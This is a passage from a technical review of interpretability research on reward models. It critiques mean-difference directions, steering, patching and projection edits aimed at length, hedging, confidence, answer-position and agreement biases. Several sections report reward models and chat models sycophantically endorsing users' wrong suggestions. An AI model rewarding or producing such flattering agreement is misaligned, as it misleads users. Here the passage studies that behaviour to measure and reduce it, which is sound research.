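Removal doubled A's lead. The edited head is (0.5, −1, −0.5), so its third weight is no longer zero. Hedging had no effect on the original score but lowers the edited one, because v was a mixture and removing it removed the whole mixture. Someone who had named v "hedging" and removed it to make the model neutral would have introduced a bias against hedging.

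Both identities hold for any v, including a random one, because none of the layers that computed the state run again. A last-layer intervention therefore doesn't test the earlier computation, and its result can be calculated from w_r, v and the readings alone.

The identities are exact only after the final normalisation. A vector added before that step also changes the divisor slightly.

### Six concept directions

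In Nadaf's test of Skywork, for example, the toolkit computes a mean-difference direction for each of six properties, along with that direction's cosine with w_r. It then adds between −2 and 2 units of the direction to the last token's state and fits a line to the change in score. The line's slope is the change in score per unit added.

| Direction | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
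|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

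In Skywork, the slope is about 2.9 times the cosine for all six directions. The steering identity implies that the ratio of slope to cosine should be the same for every direction at the last layer, because w_r · v is the length of w_r times its cosine with v. Nadaf's appendix lists the final layer as the default for both extracting and adding directions. The toolkit adds the vector just before the final normalisation, which probably explains why the ratio varies by a few percent.

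The score would change in a nearly straight line along any direction, as long as the added vector is short compared with the state. A random direction with a cosine of 0.016, for example, would give a slope of about 0.05. Nadaf takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the agreement concept is represented locally as a linear direction, but straightness doesn't distinguish that direction from a random one. The slopes, which Nadaf calls causal, add almost nothing to the cosine column.

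Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept direction. But ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of two, which suggests that at least part of this result comes simply from taking the cosines with the wrong vector, the plain average of the 19 outputs.

A slope also doesn't show how much a property matters in practice, because it is the effect of one unit along the direction. With a slope of 1, the score gap between the agreeing examples and the others is about 4 points if they lie 4 units apart on average, but only about 0.1 points if they lie 0.1 units apart. Ranking the six properties by importance would require multiplying each property's slope by the length of its original mean difference.

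### Confidence and hedging

In Skywork, the directions for confidence and hedging both raise the score, although one would expect them to be opposites. Since w_r · Δμ is a gap in average score, the positive cosines mean roughly that confident replies and hedging replies in Nadaf's examples each scored higher on average than their counterparts.

This could happen if the positive examples in both sets were better replies in some other way, such as being more complete or more carefully written. Skywork could plausibly have a strong general direction of this kind. Nadaf also computed directions from the better and worse replies for four qualities, and in Skywork the cosines between those directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92.

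The cosine between the confidence and hedging directions would help to show whether their names are right. Their cosines with w_r, 0.261 and 0.245, allow it to be anywhere between −0.87 and almost 1. If it is near −0.87, the names may be right, and a small shared component accounts for the positive effect of both. If it is near 1, the two directions are practically the same, and at least one name is wrong.

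A separate test in the same toolkit compares an authoritative reply with a hedged one that has the same content. Skywork gave the authoritative version the lower score, with an effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) of −2.08. This agrees with the hedging direction and contradicts the confidence direction. But the test used only two pairs, so the effect size shows only that both differences were negative and broadly similar in size. A t-test would give a p-value of 0.2 or more.

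The verbosity and agreement directions also conflict with how Skywork scores replies. The verbosity direction raises the score, but in three pairs Skywork scored the longer version of the same content lower. The agreement direction has the largest slope, but in two pairs Skywork scored an honest correction much higher than flattering agreement with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. But the flattering replies also endorsed something false, so the model may have penalised only the error.

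The cosines support only the claim that the average difference between particular sets of examples has a positive component along w_r. These small tests can't establish what Skywork rewards, but they show why the directions' names shouldn't be used directly in a claim such as "Skywork rewards confidence".

Nadaf proposes subtracting the agreement direction from w_r as a next step. That would leave 94 percent of the vector's length, so the edit looks small. It is still unclear whether the edit would remove a preference for agreement or for whatever else distinguished the agreeing examples.

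### Attribution against patching

Nadaf tested whether a component's attribution predicts the effect of an intervention by patching all 64 attention and MLP sublayers, one at a time, with activations copied from the rejected reply into the preferred one. Patching all 64 takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution, and Nadaf did it for only one pair per property. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

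| Pair | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

The p-values are calculated with the 64 components of a single pair as the sample, so they don't measure how much the correlation varies between pairs. The correlation also depends on the statistic used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary Pearson correlation is +0.42, which Nadaf attributes to a few extreme components.

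On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the late MLPs had the largest attributions, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31), followed by the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09).

Attribution and patching inevitably disagree in some cases, because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the score at the last token, while patching also includes its effect through later components. Suppose an early component writes a number x along a direction perpendicular to w_r, and a later one reads x and adds 5x to the score. The early component's attribution is zero, but changing x by 1 changes the score by 5. A component can also have a large attribution but no effect when ablated. Suppose it adds 3 to the score, and a later component makes up any shortfall below 3. Its attribution is 3, but ablating it leaves the score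 unchanged because the later component adds the missing 3.

Nadaf explains the weak effect of the late MLPs by redundancy of this second kind. This can't be right for the last MLP, because no later component could compensate. If the patch replaced this MLP's output at the last token with its output at the rejected reply's last token, the score would have to fall by the 5.60 units that attribution assigns to it, apart from the effect of the final normalisation.

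A more likely explanation is the way the toolkit aligns two replies of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter reply. If the preferred reply is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. The head reads only that token, and no attention sublayer follows the last MLP, so patching this MLP at the other tokens can't change the score. The result would be zero whatever the MLP contributes, as in the upper layers of Gemma-4-E4B. Redundancy may still partly explain the results for the MLPs just before the last one.

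The large effects in early layers need a different explanation. The first MLP responds mainly to the word at each position, so swapping its output throughout a reply replaces much of the information about which words the reply contains. This is close to swapping the text itself, which we would expect to change the score. The result would therefore give no reason to think that the first MLP computes anything specific to helpfulness.

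If the patch turned one reply into the other, the score should fall by about the gap between them. That gap averages 6.4 in Skywork's 200 helpfulness pairs, but the score changed by 30.31, nearly five times as much. This pair's gap may be above average, but the three largest attributions add up to only 8.41. The patched state combines the embeddings of the preferred reply's words with the first MLP's output for different words, which no text produces. This abnormal state is therefore the best explanation for the size of the effect. On Skywork's correctness pair, patching three middle attention sublayers changed the score by 13 to 16 units, also far above the average gap of 4.5, and misaligned words could again be the cause.

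Nadaf's toolkit checks for abnormal states by measuring how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, taking their covariance into account (the Mahalanobis distance). It flags distances above 2, but an ordinary activation with 4,096 coordinates has a distance of about √4,096 = 64, so this threshold would flag nearly everything unless the distance is first rescaled. The toolkit then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it changes the score by at least a tenth of the original gap. This treats a large effect as suspicious in itself, so the label can't separate genuine effects from spurious ones. It would be more informative to compare the distance with the distances of held-out replies, and the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

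Attribution can't replace intervention, and Nadaf is right to separate the two in the software. But six pairs with misaligned tokens don't show that the components with the largest attributions are unimportant in reward models. A better test would use many pairs of replies that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, and would patch only the positions that differ or the last token.

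### Probing and steering in generative models

Experiments are needed to tell whether, at earlier layers, the direction that best detects a property is also the best one for changing it. The most detailed evidence comes from language models that generate text. These models have no reward head, so the experiments measure their behaviour instead of a score, and the results may not carry over to reward models.

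Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering along the family of directions w_λ that runs from the covariance-adjusted discriminant to the mean difference. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". A direction could appear to steer well merely because it disrupted the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

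The tests covered two properties in three models, at ten layers each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the range of directions that steered best lay closer to the mean difference than the range that detected best. In the exception, an early layer of Llama, the same direction was best for both.

At the main layer, the direction with λ = τ, near the best probe for truthfulness, had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. But the mean difference was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat it by 27 to 56 percent. When Sadeghi and Becker read and steered the same texts, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank to 31 percent in the third, so it depended largely on a mismatch between the texts they read and the texts they steered.

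A simple approximation accounts for most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour, so the effect of w_λ is proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine with the mean difference. At λ = τ, this cosine is below 0.5, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is not enough to make up for the low cosine. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations of model and property. They were too low in Gemma, where λ = τ had 64 percent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness and the approximation predicted 33 percent, so other parts of the push must also matter.

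*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer's instructions (the system prompt) conflict with the user's, for example when one asks for JSON and the other for plain English. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeys the user. A covariance-adjusted direction predicted which side the model would obey with 97 percent balanced accuracy. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80 percent, so the direction is more fairly judged by its 17-point improvement over that baseline.

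The researchers then steered the model towards the developer's side in four kinds of conflict. Without steering, it followed the developer in 13.2 percent of its coherent replies. The covariance-adjusted direction separated the two outcomes best, but steering along it raised this figure only to 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0 percent. At a slightly lower strength, the average gave 39.5 percent and each probe alone gave between 11 and 26 percent.

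Averaging may work because the four probes share a component that represents the conflict in general, while the components specific to JSON or verb tense partly cancel. If each probe were the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own specific vector of length 2, with all these vectors perpendicular, the cosine with the shared vector would be 0.45 for a single probe and 0.71 for the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe fitted to all four conflicts together was close to the average by cosine similarity but steered less well.

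These results are compatible with those of Sadeghi and Becker. The covariance-adjusted direction had almost no regularisation, so it lay near the end of the family where directions steer poorly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the plain mean difference only as a detector, and it reached 81 percent. Their steering experiment therefore shows that an average of probes can steer better than a discriminant, but not how that average compares with the mean difference.

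The same experiment shows why it matters what the steered model writes. One setting appeared to raise obedience to 27.6 percent, but 98.3 percent of the replies were repetitive loops. In another case, the steered model avoided the past tense by writing in the future tense, and the automatic check counted this as the present tense. A reward model's score is a single number, so such a breakdown would be harder to notice.

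Steering sometimes fails altogether. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked in Gemma 3 4B for a distinction from behavioural economics between paper and realised gains or losses. A mean difference from 756 pairs separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones written by another model. Yet adding it at five strengths left the median change in the model's bets at zero. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one.

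The correlation between their readings and the bets was also misleading. Across all prompts, bets were 84 francs higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the reading. After controls for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and similar factors, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant, so the reading had mostly tracked the kind of prompt.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of language models. Probes on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states predicted fairly well whether the model would ignore an error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Steering along one direction did not switch the model between these behaviours at any layer or strength they tried, over 11,556 generated continuations. Steering along eight directions together changed the outcome in about 25 percent of cases where the model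 had followed the error, and had no comparable effect where the model had ignored the error.

A failure to steer is limited evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because the model may use it at another layer, represent it along several directions, or hold a second copy of it elsewhere. A success is also ambiguous, since a strong push may produce the behaviour through a process the model doesn't normally use. For a reward model, the most convincing result would be that a moderate change at an early layer moves the score one way, the opposite change moves it the other way, and neither has much effect on the scores of replies where the property is irrelevant.

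### Cosines depend on the coordinates

In theory, too, detecting and steering can require different directions. Suppose each state has two coordinates, and let v = (1, 1) and w_r = (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.71, and adding v to a state raises its score by 1. If we now measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, every state's second number becomes ten times larger, and we divide the second weight by 10 to keep all scores the same. Then v becomes (1, 10) and w_r stays (1, 0), so their cosine falls to 0.10, but adding v still raises the score by 1.

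Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, addressed this problem for language models. These models compute each word's score as the dot product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ (multiplication by the inverse of A's transpose) without changing any dot product:

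(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ

The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angles between word vectors, or between context vectors. Park and colleagues choose the geometry based on what concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, such as a word's language and its gender. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the definition of a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), using a causal inner product amounts to choosing a particular A and then taking the ordinary dot product.

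Park and colleagues prove that directions among word vectors correspond to probing and directions among context vectors correspond to steering. The causal inner product converts one into the other, much as a covariance matrix converts a filter into a pattern. The two directions for a concept generally differ in the model's original coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker's results don't conflict with the theory.

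It is less certain that this geometry reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions reported in this line of work appear practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. If so, finding that two concepts have perpendicular directions is weak evidence that the model treats them as separate.

With a reward model there is even less basis for choosing a geometry, because it has one output vector, while a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. A cosine of 0.34 with w_r depends partly on the units in which the network happens to store its states. The dot product w_r · Δμ, however, is measured in points of score and stays the same under any change of coordinates that leaves the scores unchanged.

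## Length, hedging, answer position and agreement

Removing a mean-difference direction from the last hidden state has the same effect as removing it from the reward head w_r, which leaves the head perpendicular to Δμ. Replies with the property and replies without it therefore get the same average score on the examples used to fit the direction, whatever the property is. Fein and colleagues made this edit in five reward models for length, hedging, stated confidence, answer position and agreement with the user. Because equal averages are guaranteed on the fitting examples, their results are most useful for showing whether the edit works on other texts and what it removes besides the bias.

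Three of the models belong to Skywork's V2 series, which is newer than the Skywork model Nadaf tested. They are based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. A fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI and is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project, is based on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. Most tests use questions from four sources: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers) and BIG-bench (mixed reasoning tasks).

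### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used a concise correct solution, a verbose correct one and a wrong one for each GSM8K problem. The wrong solutions average 184 words, about as long as the concise ones. The table shows how often, in percent, each model scored each correct solution above the wrong one. A model with no length bias should do so equally often for both correct versions.

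| Model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa can't tell correct from wrong solutions of similar length, so its 83.7 percent on verbose solutions comes almost entirely from a preference for long replies. Removing the direction takes away that preference and leaves a model that guesses. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They do 7 to 25 points worse when the correct solution is verbose, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to prevent a preference for length. (If the rewriting introduced errors into some solutions, part of this drop is deserved.)

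The edit closes most of the gap in three of these four models but has no significant effect in Skywork-Llama-8B. A gap can remain even though the edit makes the average scores equal, because a win rate also depends on how widely the scores vary.

To test whether the direction works on other texts, Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of chosen and rejected replies. In DeBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067, which is convincing given that the direction came only from maths solutions. It rose in the other four models, for example from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. The 0.305 may be a misprint, because it lies outside its own 95 percent interval of 0.256 to 0.298 and also appears as the figure for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

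Fein and colleagues regard these increases as a success because the edit is supposed to undo a penalty on long replies. But the correlations were already positive before the edit, so on this benchmark there was no obvious penalty to undo. Longer replies in RewardBench 2 may simply be better, in which case a positive correlation is harmless. The direction may also represent padding in maths solutions, which these models score lower, rather than length in general, but the correlations alone can't confirm either explanation.

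### Hedging

The two replies in each hedging pair differ only in their opening phrase. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, then a direct wrong answer.

The models often violate this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, from 9.4 points in DeBERTa to 30.6 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the edit, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

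In the ideal order, a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Equal average scores for hedged and direct answers don't guarantee this. The next table shows how often each model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version. It separates questions that the model got right without any hedging from those it got wrong, and averages the percentages across the four question sets.

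| Model | Got it right: before | Got it right: after | Got it wrong: before | Got it wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70 | 59 | 54 | 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99 | 63 | 91 | 39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97 | 68 | 92 | 48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95 | 72 | 74 | 33 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98 | 65 | 94 | 39 |

After the edit, every model on average scores direct replies above hedged ones on questions it gets right, and hedged replies above direct ones on questions it gets wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that the preference now follows the model's true uncertainty. But splitting the questions this way could produce some of the pattern. A model gets a question right when it scores the direct correct answer above the wrong answers, and a high score for that answer also helps it outscore its own hedged version. A fairer test would split the questions by whether the model gets a differently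 worded version right.

Comparisons from RewardBench 2 give better evidence that the direction's name is accurate. The edit reversed the preferred reply in 257 of them. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each reply expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told which one was newly preferred. The newly preferred replies averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. Because the edit raises the scores of replies with high hedging readings relative to the others, this difference shows that the reading tracks expressed uncertainty on new prompts, at least modestly.

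But the direction captures more than hedging, probably because a hedge also shifts the last hidden state along a general direction for reply quality. In one Skywork model, removing the direction shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies on RewardBench 2 from 20.22 to 5.23 points. Fein and colleagues see such narrowing as a sign that the edit removes spurious correlations, but then hedging would account for three quarters of the gap in a benchmark about correctness, safety and following instructions, which is hard to believe. None of the three Skywork models lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy from this edit, so the edited head must still have ranked the replies in much the same way.

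### Stated confidence

Fein and colleagues tested explicit statements of confidence by appending "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recording which version the reward model scored highest. They computed the rank correlation between the preferred level and whether the model had picked the correct answer when the answers had no suffix. The correlation is high if the model rewards confidence mainly on questions it can answer.

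They built a direction for each level, made the directions perpendicular to one another, and removed them at several strengths:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 0.5, half of the reading remains. With α = 1, none does, and with α = 1.5 the reading changes sign.

| Model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
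| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubles the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cuts it by more than half in Skywork-Llama-8B. To see how the same removal can have opposite effects, suppose that changing "low" to "high" affects the score both through the direction v and through the rest of the state.

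| | Effect through v | Effect through the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, can answer | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Model 1, can't answer | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Model 2, can answer | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Model 2, can't answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Model 1 always prefers "high" because a constant bias along v hides the useful signal in the rest of the state. Removing v makes it perfectly calibrated. Model 2 is already perfectly calibrated, and its signal is the difference between +3 and +1 along v. Removing v leaves −2 in both cases, so Model 2 then always prefers "low". The average effect along v is a bias, and the variation around that average is information about correctness. Both lie along v, so removing v to eliminate the bias also eliminates the information.

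Half strength did not lower the correlation in any model, so it seems the safer setting. But Fein and colleagues compared strengths on the same examples they used to report the results. Someone choosing a strength for a new model would need separate labelled questions.

A direction can also capture correctness if the fitting examples associate the bias with it. Suppose confidence shifts the state by (1, 0), correctness shifts it by (0, 1), and w_r = (1, 2). If the confident replies are correct 50 percentage points more often than the others, the mean difference is (1, 0.5). Removing this direction changes the head to (−0.6, 1.2). The weight on correctness falls from 2 to 1.2, and the weight on confidence falls from 1 to −0.6. Confident replies then score the same as the others on average, but only because the penalty for confidence cancels their advantage in correctness.

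He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is general. If an unwanted attribute is statistically associated with the property one wants to predict, any linear edit that equalises the overall average state across the attribute's values must either remove the linear signal for that property or leave the attribute linearly detectable among examples with the same value of the property.

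The main example from He and colleagues is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, where the useful property is a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute is a chest tube. About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. After a standard linear erasure, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore remove the tube's effect within each diagnosis. This restored most of the accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs that the standard erasure had lost. The hedging pairs already allow a similar comparison because both replies give the same answer, but the method has only been tested on images.

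### Answer position

Fein and colleagues measured position bias by putting the correct answer to a multiple-choice question in each position from A to D and comparing a model's accuracy across the four versions. In another format, the question listed the options in a sentence, with the correct one first or last. The directions contrast correct answers in different positions.

Reported deviations across positions range from 2 to 28 percent. For single question sets in the multiple-choice format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on the maths questions. DeBERTa favours the last option, while the newer models tend to favour the first over the last.

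Removal worked well in DeBERTa on maths, where the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It fell less in the AllenAI model, from 10.8 to 7.9, and stayed at about 7.6 in Skywork-Llama-8B. On MMLU with the options in a sentence, the gap between first and last position grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and fell only from 19.1 to 18.2 in DeBERTa.

### The cost on RewardBench 2

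Before any edit, the five models averaged 70.1 percent accuracy on RewardBench 2. Removing the hedging direction left the average at 70.1, while removing the length direction, the position direction, or all three together lowered it to 69.3. The largest loss in a single model was 2.3 points, in DeBERTa after the confidence edit, but DeBERTa's accuracy before any edit was 26.4 percent, already close to chance.

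Fein and colleagues call these losses acceptable because a statistical test ruled out an average loss of 5 points or more. They chose 5 points because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit could drop the best model to fifth place and still pass. The measured losses are much smaller than 5 points and are better evidence for the edits than the test result is.

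Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that an edit removed only the bias. Lamparth (2026) proves in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a swap of one bias for another can look identical on the data used to evaluate the reward model.

### Agreement with the user

The agreement test adds a sentence such as "I think the answer is Paris" to the question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answers correctly without the suggestion. This filter matters because favoring the user's suggestion is reasonable when the model can't identify the correct answer on its own.

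| Model | Endorses a wrong suggestion | Endorses a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The models choose the suggested wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases where they would otherwise have chosen the right one. DeBERTa's results are hard to attribute to flattery, however, because it chose the correct answer every time without a suggestion but only 60.2 percent of the time when the user endorsed that answer. Any change to the prompt may disturb its choices. A control with an irrelevant extra sentence would show how much of the effect in each model comes from the suggestion.

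To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues computed the mean difference between replies that agree with the user's suggestion and replies that give another answer. The next table shows the effect of removing this difference, as percentages averaged over the four question sets. The last two columns cover questions the model gets wrong without a suggestion, where a correct suggestion should help.

| Model | Wrong suggestion endorsed: before | After | Correct suggestion helps: before | After |
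|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |

The edit reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement in every model. In the AllenAI model, helpful agreement fell by more than half. Harmful agreement hardly changed on average, but rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent on the maths questions. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same directions as useful signals and is therefore a complex bias.

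The choice of contrast could explain much of this result. A direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing replies represents agreement in general. If replies that agree with true statements and replies that agree with false ones have similar readings along this direction, removing it has to lower the scores of both. The edit would fail even if the model represented unwarranted agreement simply, along some other direction.

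*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found the same side effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Users stated opposite positions in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and the reverse. On some topics, the model agreed with both. Steering along the difference between disagreement and agreement reduced this two-sided agreement by 89 percent, but also reduced agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent. The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement varied along fairly distinct sets of directions, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both sets.

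A different contrast can better separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed a mean difference for each kind of agreement, using questions that the chat model could answer by itself. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but almost perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of 0.07. Steering along either direction strongly changed the corresponding kind of agreement and had very little effect on the other. The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

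This doesn't require a special representation of sycophancy. Suppose agreement shifts the state by a and a true answer shifts it by t, where a and t are perpendicular and equally long. The direction for agreeing with false claims is then proportional to a − t, and the one for agreeing with true claims to a + t. Their cosine is zero, although the model represents only agreement and truth. In the early layers, the cosine would be near 1 because those layers don't yet represent whether the answer is true. If a reward model works this way, an edit could lower the weight on agreement and raise the weight on truth. Fein and colleagues edited only the last layer, with a contrast that ignores truth, so we don't yet know whether such an edit would work in their models.

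An earlier method changes the score without trying to make the model neutral. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic replies and subtracted a multiple of its output from the score:

new score = score − λ × (sycophancy score)

In projection removal, the angle between v and w_r determines the size of the correction, while here the researcher chooses λ and can actively penalise the property. Researchers tested this with feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Selecting replies by the original score made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, and selecting by the new score made it depend less. But poems have no correct verdict, so this test couldn't show whether the penalty also suppresses agreement when the user is right.

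### Do "low" and "high" complexity describe the bias?

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and answer position as low-complexity biases, which simple linear directions can capture. They classify agreement and sensitivity to writing style as high-complexity. To measure style sensitivity, they compared each reply's probability under one language model with its probability under nine others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

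The edit's success can't justify this classification by itself, because they define high complexity partly by resistance to linear edits. They therefore ran a separate test with iterative nullspace projection. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method to remove unwanted information from vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict a label, removes the classifier's direction from every vector, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing.

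In their test on word vectors, the first classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0 percent of the time, because the method removes only the information a linear classifier can use.

Fein and colleagues ran one round on the last hidden states. They reasoned that if a single direction captures a bias, a second classifier should perform close to chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

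| Contrast | AUROC of the first classifier | AUROC of the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or correct suggestions | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

These results group the biases differently from the classification. Style resembles position, since in both cases the first classifier is moderately good and the second performs close to chance. Length leaves the most behind, though it is supposedly a simple bias.

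For agreement, the edit removed the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, while the classifiers tried to tell agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. The classifiers had poor accuracy because the last hidden state contains little linear information to tell these two kinds of agreement apart, which helps to explain why the edit affected helpful agreement too. Their poor accuracy doesn't show that agreement itself is complex, and agreeing and disagreeing replies might be just as easy to separate as hedged and direct ones.

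There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the test. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the average vector is the same for every label. With two labels, removing the mean difference always makes the averages equal. One direction is therefore enough for any pair of labels, including labels that someone assigned by tossing a coin. (This holds for the examples used to compute the direction. On new examples a classifier may still find something, and as He and colleagues point out, a failed probe on the fitting data is no evidence about new data.)

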